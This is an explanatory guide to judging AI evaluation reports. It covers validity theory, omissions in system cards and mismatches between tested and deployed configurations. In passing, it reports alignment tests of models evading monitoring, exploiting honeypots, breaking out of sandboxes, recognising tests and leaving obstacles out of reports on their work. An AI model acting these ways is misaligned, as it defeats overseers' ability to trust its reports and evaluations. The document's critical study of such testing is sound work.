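# How to Judge and Write AI Model Evaluation Reports: What They Measure and What They Leave Out

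## What evaluation reports are and what makes a measurement valid

Companies that develop large AI models test each new model and publish part of the results. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as writing software or finding security holes. Others measure how it behaves, such as whether it lies to users or helps with dangerous requests. Customers use the published results to choose a product, and regulators use them to judge whether a developer has taken enough care. Both groups infer how a model will behave in the future from its scores on a limited set of tests. The theory of when such inferences are valid comes mostly from psychology and education, where scholars have debated it for about a century.

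### The documents

A *model card* describes who made a trained model, what it is for and how well it performs. A *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and often the grounds for releasing it. *Evaluation report* is the wider term for any published account of tests, whether by a developer, an academic group or a government institute. In a *risk report*, a developer uses the test results and the protections in place to make a case for how much danger its models pose and whether that danger is acceptable. Model cards mainly help people choose a model, while system cards and risk reports help people judge whether the developer should release one and under what restrictions.

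The first of these reports was the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted every released model to come with a record of one to two pages under nine headings, with results broken down by groups such as age or skin type. Their two sample cards covered models built for a single job, one to detect smiling faces and the other to detect toxic comments. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a US government report, Meta introduced system cards in February 2022 because products often combine several models. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023. By 2026 developers were issuing system cards with each release, and a card could contain hundreds of pages of test results.

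No common standard governed this growth. The model-card template has no dedicated section for safety tests. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a new reporting format, attributes this gap to the template being older than general-purpose AI. Developers also use the term "system card" in different ways, as the AI Research Center (2026) shows in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described a product in which a router passed each request to one of several models, but the card's main evaluations covered only particular models within that product. Anthropic uses the term for a document that covers a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to deploy it.

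### What there is to test

Suppose a furniture shop pays to use a language model to answer customers' emails. The model's *weights* are the numbers, typically billions of them, that are set during training and define the model. Every customer using that version of the model, including the shop, uses the same weights.

An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions, history, tools and memory. The instance that answers an email about a cracked table leg has the shop's instructions, the earlier messages in that thread and access to the order database. Another instance, running at the same time on the same weights, is answering an email about a late sofa and has a different history.

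The *configuration* is everything besides the weights that the developer or the shop sets. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation), the tools, how much the model reasons before it answers, and the software that serves the model. It also includes the *safeguards*: classifiers, filters and monitors that block or flag the model's inputs or outputs, such as a filter that stops any reply containing a card number.

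Before the assistant goes live, the shop tries it on 200 old emails. The *harness* is the software that runs this trial. It feeds in each email, connects a dummy order database and stores the reply. The *grader* scores the reply. A short program can check a refund amount, but judging whether a reply is misleading takes a person or a second model.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when it tries, such as whether the assistant can work out a partial refund, or break into the payment system if told to. A *propensity evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it promises refunds against the rules to calm an angry customer. In a *safeguard evaluation*, testers attack the protection around the model, for example by trying to get a card number past the filter.

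These results support different conclusions. A low capability score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. A low rate of misconduct applies only to the situations the testers thought of, and a filter that stopped every attack in testing may not stop more skilled or persistent attackers. One kind of result also can't replace another. A model that could break into the payment system but never did so in testing poses a different risk to the shop than a model that could not.

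### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model might answer 91% of 200 emails correctly on Monday and 94% of the same emails on Tuesday. A new grader or different emails could change the score further. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model testing, points out that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can give repeatable scores and still cover too little of the property it is meant to measure.

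The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), define *validity* as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use. On this view, validity belongs to the meaning people attach to a score rather than to the test itself. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) sets out this view at length.

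*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) gives a medical example. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. The test remains useful for monitoring a cancer after diagnosis and treatment.

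*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a rival "correspondence" account, in which validity is a feature of the instrument or its results. One way to establish validity on this account is to show that the measured property causes the score. The use-based view is more practical for AI reports because a developer, a shop and a regulator may use the same score for three different purposes.

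*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test result predicts behaviour in real use. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a procedure in which the investigator gives the test, later takes an independent measure of the outcome of interest (the criterion), and correlates the two. In their example, a worker's score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in whether the worker can manipulate blocks. For an AI model, the criterion would be how often some behaviour occurs in *production*, meaning real use by customers or staff.

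Often no adequate criterion exists. The tester is then trying to measure a *construct*, a property such as anxiety in a person or honesty in a model. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the score reflects that property and not something else.

Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. But claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks further and finds that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results make ambition look like a poor explanation and support the anxiety interpretation,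 which they could have contradicted.

AI researchers have adopted this way of ruling out rival explanations. One question in the scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is whether a study can distinguish strategic deception from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Messick names two ways construct validity can fail. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow, as when a test of hacking skill consists only of website puzzles and leaves out most of hacking. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the property being measured affects the score. This can lower the score, as when a model solves a mathematics problem but loses the mark over the required answer format, or raise it, as when the test questions were in the training data.

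Evaluators can establish a test's predictive validity only by correlating its results with an outcome they can observe. There is little or no record of rare or catastrophic conduct to use for this, so a developer's claims about such conduct have to rely on construct validity, which takes more kinds of evidence to establish.

### From a score to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed that anyone who relies on a score should write out the inferences that lead from the test responses to the intended use, then judge whether the argument is complete and its assumptions plausible. Cook and Hatala explain the four inferences he identified: scoring, from a performance to a mark; generalization, from the marks to performance across the whole test domain; extrapolation, from the test setting to real life; and decision, from real-life performance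 to an action. According to *The interpretation-use argument* (2024), Kane offered these four as examples, not a checklist.

Developers often make claims about a model's properties, so in AI reports it helps to treat the property as a separate step in the argument. A reader who acts on a report accepts that the score on the test items reflects the property, that the model will show the property in the intended use, and that this supports the decision.

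The furniture shop is again the example, with invented figures. The developer's system card reports that the model scored 97% on an honesty test. The test has 400 questions about people and products that do not exist, and a response passes if it says that the model does not know. The shop's manager reads the figure and considers letting replies go out without staff checking them.

The first thing to doubt is whether the responses were graded correctly. A pass rate of 97% means that the grader, a second model, passed 388 of 400 responses. Suppose it passes any response that expresses doubt, including "I'm not certain, but the chair came out in 2019". If a person rereads 50 of the passes and finds five that should have failed for this reason, about a tenth of all the passes are probably wrong, and the correct pass rate is closer to 87%.

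If the test's makers produced all 400 questions from one template by swapping in new names, the model has been asked nearly the same question 400 times. Its score may predict how well it handles more questions from that template, but not how well it handles other questions without an answer, such as one about the delivery date of a real product when nobody has set that date.

Even a sound score on varied items may reflect a property other than the one the test is meant to measure. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get 100% on this test, so the score cannot distinguish honesty from reluctance to answer. Adding questions with known answers would reveal the difference. The test also leaves out much of what people mean by honesty, such as admitting a mistake.

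In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue that this kind of trouble arises because AI researchers and practitioners tend to go straight from a broad background concept to an instrument. Social scientists first define the concept explicitly, and only then develop an instrument and take measurements. The same doubt applies to capability scores. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask whether strong results in mathematics indicate broad reasoning ability or only skill at mathematics tests.

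A model that was honest throughout the test may not be honest in real use, because the configuration and the pressure change even though the weights don't. In the test, it answered single questions with no tools and no instructions. In the shop, its system prompt requires it to settle every complaint in one reply, and it reads from a database in which some delivery dates are blank. When an impatient customer is waiting, it may make up a plausible date.

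Suppose, finally, that the 97% does carry over. If 200 emails a week ask something that the shop's records do not answer, the assistant will invent about six replies. The score doesn't show whether that is acceptable, which depends partly on what the invented replies contain. A wrong colour name does little harm, but a false promise of a refund may cost the shop a good deal. It also depends on how much the shop would have to pay someone to read every reply.

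Studies can support each step of an argument separately without supporting its conclusion. Reynolds (2026) illustrates this in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* with a hypothetical case from legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant texts come with the question. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. But the application also misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, which makes those finished memos defective. Both findings can still be true because neither study looked for omissions.

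Reynolds looks for such gaps by comparing what one study ends with to what the next begins with in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. Any mismatch requires further evidence to bridge it.

The five can all match and the combined conclusion can still be wrong. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the state of a draft (sound or defective) and $Z$ the state of the final text after review. Then

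$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d,\, B)\; P(D=d \mid B)$$

One study may give $P(D \mid B)$, how often systems with a given benchmark score produce defective drafts. Another may give $P(Z \mid D)$, how well review works on drafts in general. But the formula uses $P(Z \mid D, B)$, how well review works on drafts from systems with that particular score. In general, a reader can substitute $P(Z \mid D)$ for $P(Z \mid D, B)$ only if the score gives no further information about whether review will succeed once the state of the draft is known.

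If reviewers' catch rate is pooled across systems, it can be wrong for each one. In an invented example, a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100, all with omissions, and reviewers catch 5. A low-scoring system produces 40 defective drafts in 100, all with made-up citations, and reviewers catch all 40. Together, reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to the high-scoring system predicts that one defective draft in 100 gets past review, but the true number is five.

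The furniture shop can have the assistant, in the exact configuration it plans to use, answer a few hundred of the shop's own emails, and have staff look for invented replies. Reynolds calls this replacement, meaning that direct evidence from the intended setting takes the place of the long chain of inference from the benchmark, so the shop does not have to repair the whole chain. The result would bear on the shop's decision as long as the configuration and the kind of email stayed the same, but it would not make the developer's 97% a better measure of honesty.

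## Finding what a report covers and what it leaves out

The manager of the furniture shop took one figure from a system card. A more useful figure, such as how often the model makes up an answer when a database entry is blank, might be elsewhere in the card, in another document, or nowhere. To find out, a reader can list what the developer has published.

### Taking an inventory

It helps to list the topics before opening the card, because omissions are easy to miss in a long document. Six topics cover most of what developers report: the model's capabilities, misuse by its users, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer and users intend), safeguards, the developer's own use of the model, and testing by outsiders. Under each topic, the reader can note which tests appear, how many pages they take up and who ran them. The list should also include whatever the decision depends on, which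 for the shop is invented replies.

The system card is often only one of several documents. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it reported its tests of dangerous capabilities in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It published scores for legal, scientific and office work in a launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company's index page, *Deployment safety*, lists further cards and addenda for related models. A topic missing from an addendum may be covered in the original card, but those results are for a different model.

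Developers also revise cards after publishing them. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one business simulation from "max effort" to "high effort". Readers should therefore note the date of their copy and check its change log.

Comparing the contents lists of related documents can reveal a missing test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes a test of whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, while it works on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the same test. Between the two, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two other models. Its contents list has the neighbouring tests in the same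 order but no honeypot test. Readers can't tell from the list whether OpenAI skipped the test for these models or ran it and left it out.

### The newest system cards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The two Claude versions are the same model with different safeguards. Fable blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

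The table compares the two companies' cards, based on the contents list of OpenAI's card, section-by-section reviews of both cards by Zvi Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi), and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Topic | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Biology, hacking, AI research, an overall capability index |
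| Misuse | Models of how attackers might use the system; resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules) | Biology trials with expert teams; harmlessness tests |
| Alignment | Honesty about obstacles met during work, awareness of being tested, evasion of monitoring | Changes since the previous risk assessment; tests of specific misconduct, such as publishing harmful software packages |
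| Safeguards | A section of its own, including limits on access | A section of its own; older models answer some of the requests that Fable blocks |
| Internal use | A section of its own | Estimated effect on the pace of Anthropic's research |
| Outside testing | UK AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | UK AI Security Institute, METR, Frontier Design |

Every cell in both columns is filled, so on this evidence both cards cover all six topics. But readers can't tell much about the quality of the evidence from a filled cell. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own biology tests as showing very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. A reader who saw only that "outside testing" was present would miss this disagreement.

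Mowshowitz's main complaint about the biology and hacking sections of the Anthropic card is that they don't make clear what result would have put the model over the company's next risk threshold. For AI research, the threshold was a doubling of the pace of Anthropic's progress, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached it. Mowshowitz disputed this, citing an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The estimate doesn't settle the matter because it concerned a different internal model, though one he considers reasonably close in capability. But he could make a specific objection only because Anthropic had stated a numerical threshold.

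Page counts give a rough idea of where a developer put its effort. In the GPT-6 Astra card, alignment takes up about 23 of the first 70 pages. Another 28 or so cover monitorability, meaning how well people or software can catch misconduct by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined since GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks gets four pages, training data about one, and the outside evaluations of alignment and monitorability about three in total. Readers who count by heading alone would underestimate how much the card contains on internal use. The section on internal deployment is less than a page long, but five pages of the alignment section forecast misconduct from records of OpenAI staff using Codex, its programming tool.

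Model and system cards vary greatly in length. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to a review titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 cards totaling roughly 476,000 words and found that Anthropic's were the longest on average. The number of quantitative tests reported in these cards ranges from a handful to dozens. Some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests or to the decision to release the model.

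That variety makes it hard to compare developers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the online index that grew out of the project, covers nine developers. Its most recent entries include Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, both from September 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, both from August. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. An inventory of an earlier Grok model would have had mostly empty rows, reflecting xAI's publishing habits at least as much as the model's behaviour.

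### What audits of completeness have found

An inventory shows which tests a report includes. Researchers have also audited reports to see whether they describe their tests well enough for outsiders to interpret the results.

The most detailed of these audits, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), covers three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares what they report about each test of chemical or biological knowledge with a 28-item checklist called STREAM. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti then resolved disagreements together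 and invited the companies to comment.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. Descriptions of individual tests were much less complete. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No report included an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions about the model.

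Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report of the time was probably worse. But the audit covers only one area of risk, and cards have changed a lot since spring 2025. Reed and colleagues also judged how well developers described their tests, so a well-designed test could score badly if it was poorly described.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more results in less detail. Its monitoring tool collects public results into one database and checks which fields are filled in. The database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. In that database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of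 the fields in the tool's scheme.

When a developer and an outside party both reported results, the outside party filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developer filled in 0.0%. Only one party reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually have no second score to check against. When more than one organisation reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

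The tool relies on a shared database, so it may count a setting as missing when the developer stated it in a report but nobody entered it in the database. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what a reader can easily look up than of what developers have reported.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, which includes far more than test results. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, published by the research group TAIRC. Developers disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens once people use the models. The average also depends on which companies and questions the index includes each year, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular developer became more secretive.

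TAIRC's article also cites a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The sections developers most often left blank included those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. The model-card template had been in use for years by then, so a standard heading is evidently not enough to get developers to fill in a section.

### Why something is missing

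A developer may not have run the test, or may have run it without reporting it, reported a score without the method, or withheld details because they are dangerous. An inventory often can't show which happened, but other documents sometimes can.

The simplest kind of gap in a report is a test that the developer had not run, and the o3 report has one. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list. Both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues point out that the easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement. OpenAI published its report before SecureBio made the recommendation, so the omission was hardly a lapse,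 but the report still gave readers the wrong impression that o3 was no better than o1 on the test's subject matter.

Tests that a developer ran but did not report are the hardest omissions to detect. A reader can look for signs of them in places such as an earlier card that included the test or a statement from an outside tester. Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.2 shows how much one unreported result could matter. In a company test of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and the company's Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports the company's claim that Mythos found 10.2% more, along with a footnote that describes the two models as roughly on par in Anthropic's other evaluations. Without the footnote, readers could have concluded from the same accurate figure that Mythos had a clear lead.

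Both companies publish unfavourable results. OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests and more often left out obstacles when they described their work. Anthropic reported that its 5.2 models suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. These admissions make it less likely that either company hides every bad result, but they don't show that either company reports all of them.

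A report can also leave out another organisation's results. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with other Gemini models, although scores for human experts existed. When Reed and colleagues added those scores for comparison, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favoured the model on one of the six tests because the experts had taken a harder version. Even so, the results now looked like expert-level performance rather than just a modest improvement on earlier models.

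It is easier to notice when a report gives a score without explaining how it was measured. For example, the Opus 4 report gave results for 33 private questions about biological weapons but did not describe the questions in enough detail to show whether they required planning or only recall.

In a later example, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6.2 reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the two models ran at different reasoning settings, and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a fallback model took part in them. Depending on how Fable would have done on those nine, its score over all 122 could fall anywhere in a range about seven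 points wide, so the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller than 5.5 points.

The clearest case of withholding details for safety is the security firm Irregular's test of GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI. The model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the flaws were still going through responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing details. Readers learn what the model did and how serious one flaw was, but they can't check the finding.

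### Reasons for withholding, and how far they go

Safety is a good reason to withhold an unpatched flaw or a question about making a weapon, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many questions a test has, who graded the answers or how human experts scored. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published an example with its dangerous parts blacked out, and that such redaction can usually preserve what a reader needs. Safety can also stop being a reason to withhold something, so once the makers have fixed the flaws that Irregular found, readers can reasonably expect the details.

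Developers may also keep test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. That is a reason to keep most of a test secret, but releasing one question from a set of 33 would reveal only about 3% of it and would show readers what kind of task the model faced.

Copying is a more recent concern. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the company hides its models' step-by-step reasoning because a competitor or criminal could train another model on it and gain some of the same abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI reports that new defences cut the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The risk comes from material that someone could use for training, so it does not extend to counts, such as how often the reasoning mentioned being tested. A few short excerpts would also be of little use to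 a copier.

OpenAI also mentions intellectual property, and commercial secrecy probably explains many other gaps. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A customer can judge the model's test results without knowing its architecture. Secrecy about training data is a bigger problem because it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the model had already seen the test questions.

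Reporting also takes time and effort. Developers sometimes test under tight deadlines, and Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier reporting schemes failed to catch on partly because people had to fill in new forms by hand. But many of the missing details take almost no work to supply. A developer must choose a prompt format before running a test, and the number of questions is often in the benchmark's original paper.

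A developer can state what it has left out, whatever the reason. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* recommends stating the type of information withheld, why it was withheld, how it was reviewed, and how the omission limits independent checking. Similarly, analysts in the STREAM audit gave a report credit for a detail withheld as sensitive if an outside party had vouched for the hidden material.

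### What an absence implies

Readers should infer more from a missing test result when the developer could easily have provided it. If a test is cheap to run, competitors report it and a good result would help sales, its absence is mild evidence that the model did poorly or that the developer expected it to. If the test is new, expensive or dangerous to describe, its absence is much weaker evidence. Readers can't assume in either case that the model would have passed.

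| Missing item | What a reader can conclude | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A whole topic, such as internal use | The report gives no support for claims about it | The developer did no testing; the results may be in another document |
| A test that appeared in the previous card | The old result may no longer hold, and the developer should explain the change | The new model did worse |
| Number of questions, or an example | The difficulty and breadth of the test are unknown | The test is a bad one |
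| Scores for human experts or earlier models | The reader can't tell whether the score is high | The model performs below expert level |
| Tools, reasoning effort or active safeguards | The score is unsafe to compare with others, and a low capability score may be too low | The developer chose the settings to flatter the model |
| A result that would have changed the conclusion | The conclusion rests on the developer's judgement | The conclusion is wrong |
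| Unfavourable results | The developer may have selected what to report | The model has no weaknesses, or the developer is hiding some |
| Outside testing | The developer is the only source for the results | The results are false |
| Details withheld as dangerous | The finding depends on trust in whoever saw them | The finding is weak |
| Information about training data | The model may have seen the test questions before | It did see them |

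## Identifying which version of the system was tested

Even a well-documented score may come from a different system than the one a customer gets. Evaluators choose which version of the weights to test and whether to leave the safeguards on. They also choose the harness and tools, how long the model may reason, and how many attempts it gets. Any of these can differ between the test and the product.

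The right settings depend on the claim the test is meant to support. To support a claim about the most a model could do for a skilled attacker, testers should use the strongest version, with its safeguards off and plenty of resources. To support a claim about what will happen to the furniture shop's customers, they should use the configuration the shop will run. The table shows how each choice usually changes a score. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words, and a token budget limits how much a model can write while it works.

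| Choice | Usual effect on the score | Setting for maximum capability | Setting for risk to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training snapshot | Later versions usually score higher, but late training can weaken some skills | The strongest version anyone can use, including the developer's staff | The released version |
| Safeguards | Turning them on lowers scores on the topics they block | Off | On, with separate attempts to defeat them |
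| Harness and tools | Better ones raise capability scores, and more tools give a model more ways to do harm | The best available | Those in the product |
| Reasoning effort and token budget | More usually helps, up to a point | High enough that a further increase adds nothing | The default, plus any setting that users can select |
| Number of attempts | More attempts make at least one success likelier | As many as a determined user could afford | One, if the user acts on the first answer |

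### Training snapshots

Developers save copies of a model's weights at various points in training, and each copy is called a *snapshot*, or checkpoint. Outside testers who must finish before launch may receive an early snapshot. Anthropic states in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted, so readers of that card need only look for the exceptions.

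METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 are such an exception. METR received a version called Model 3 Early, which, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR thought it unlikely that this version could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. That conclusion also applies to the released model, because a weaker model is even less likely to manage it. METR also found the early version to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but the released model could have lost some of that gain. Neither finding shows how honest or careful the released model is, because further training can make a model's behavior better or worse.

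Mowshowitz considers it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below its own threshold for speeding up AI research. His evidence is the difference between the versions, but ordinary late training could also have produced that difference. He also notes that Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing the day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Weakening the model would therefore have gained the company little.

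METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out four days before the release and is easy to confuse with those tests, but it covers unreleased models under code names. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and METR's estimate of the research speed-up is for Model 4. Readers therefore had two sets of METR findings within a week, and neither was about the exact model on sale.

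Testing a stronger version than the one released does more harm when the developer uses the result to advertise. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an entry under that name took second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. Its announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but the site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They then added the released version, which ranked 32nd, as TechCrunch reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025). The votes fairly measured how much people liked the experimental version but greatly overstated how much they would like the released one.

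A product name does not always identify a single snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, says that ChatGPT had moved to a new GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the previous one. The card distinguishes them by month of release. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so a ChatGPT user who consulted that evaluation in September would have been reading about the earlier version.

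### Safeguards on or off

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share one set of weights, so their scores differ mainly because of the safeguards. On tests of hacking skill, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 about matched it. Anthropic explains that when Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The Mythos score shows what a vetted partner can do with the model, and what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or defeating the classifiers. The Fable score shows what ordinary users get if they don't try to defeat the classifiers.

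To judge the risk from users who do try, a reader also needs to know how well the classifiers resist attack. Anthropic reports attacks by its own staff and outsiders, and concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

The same classifiers can also distort a test of the model's general ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming test ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a Fable score from that run would mostly reflect Opus 4.8. Results can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an Opus model automatically and the user sees a notice, but programs that call the model directly get no automatic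 fallback by default. A test harness that calls the model directly might therefore record a blocked request as a wrong answer.

A Fable score can therefore change between versions even if the model's ability stays the same. Let $b$ be the share of test items that the safeguards pass to a fallback model, $s_M$ the score of the underlying model and $s_F$ the score of the fallback. If the blocked items are typical of the test, the combined score is

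$$s = (1-b)\,s_M + b\,s_F$$

If the underlying model scores 80%, the fallback scores 50% and the safeguards divert 40% of the items to the fallback, the combined score is 68%. If the developer then relaxes the classifiers so that they divert only 16%, the score rises to about 75% with the same weights. A cut of that size is realistic, since Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 40% fewer in biology. The fallback can also vary by topic. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

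In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic promises to note which of the two each test used. Readers should look for that note before comparing a figure with anything else.

A system prompt can also act as a safeguard. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, it found that some responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product. The furniture shop writes its own system prompt, so its assistant may not benefit from that fix.

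### Harness and tools

The same model can get very different scores on the same test in two harnesses. Suppose a test consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. In this invented example, a model scores 60% in the standard harness that the test's organisers use for every developer's models. It scores 95% in a second harness that lets it use its developer's features for managing context, the record of earlier steps that the model can draw on.

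The 35-point gap comes from the software around the model. In a long puzzle, the record of past moves keeps growing, and a model that loses track of what it has already tried will waste moves or repeat mistakes. Good context management keeps the useful parts of the record available.

The 60% is the fairer figure for comparing the model with others, because they all ran in the standard harness. The 95% is better evidence of what the model can do with its developer's software, but comparing it with a rival's standard score gives the model an advantage the rival didn't have. A customer who builds a product on the model with different software can't rely on either figure.

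Smaller features of a harness also matter. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, by TAIRC, describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording the instructions changed both the scores and the models' ranking. Later research traced some of that effect to rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. Readers therefore need both the prompt and the scoring rule to understand why a score changed.

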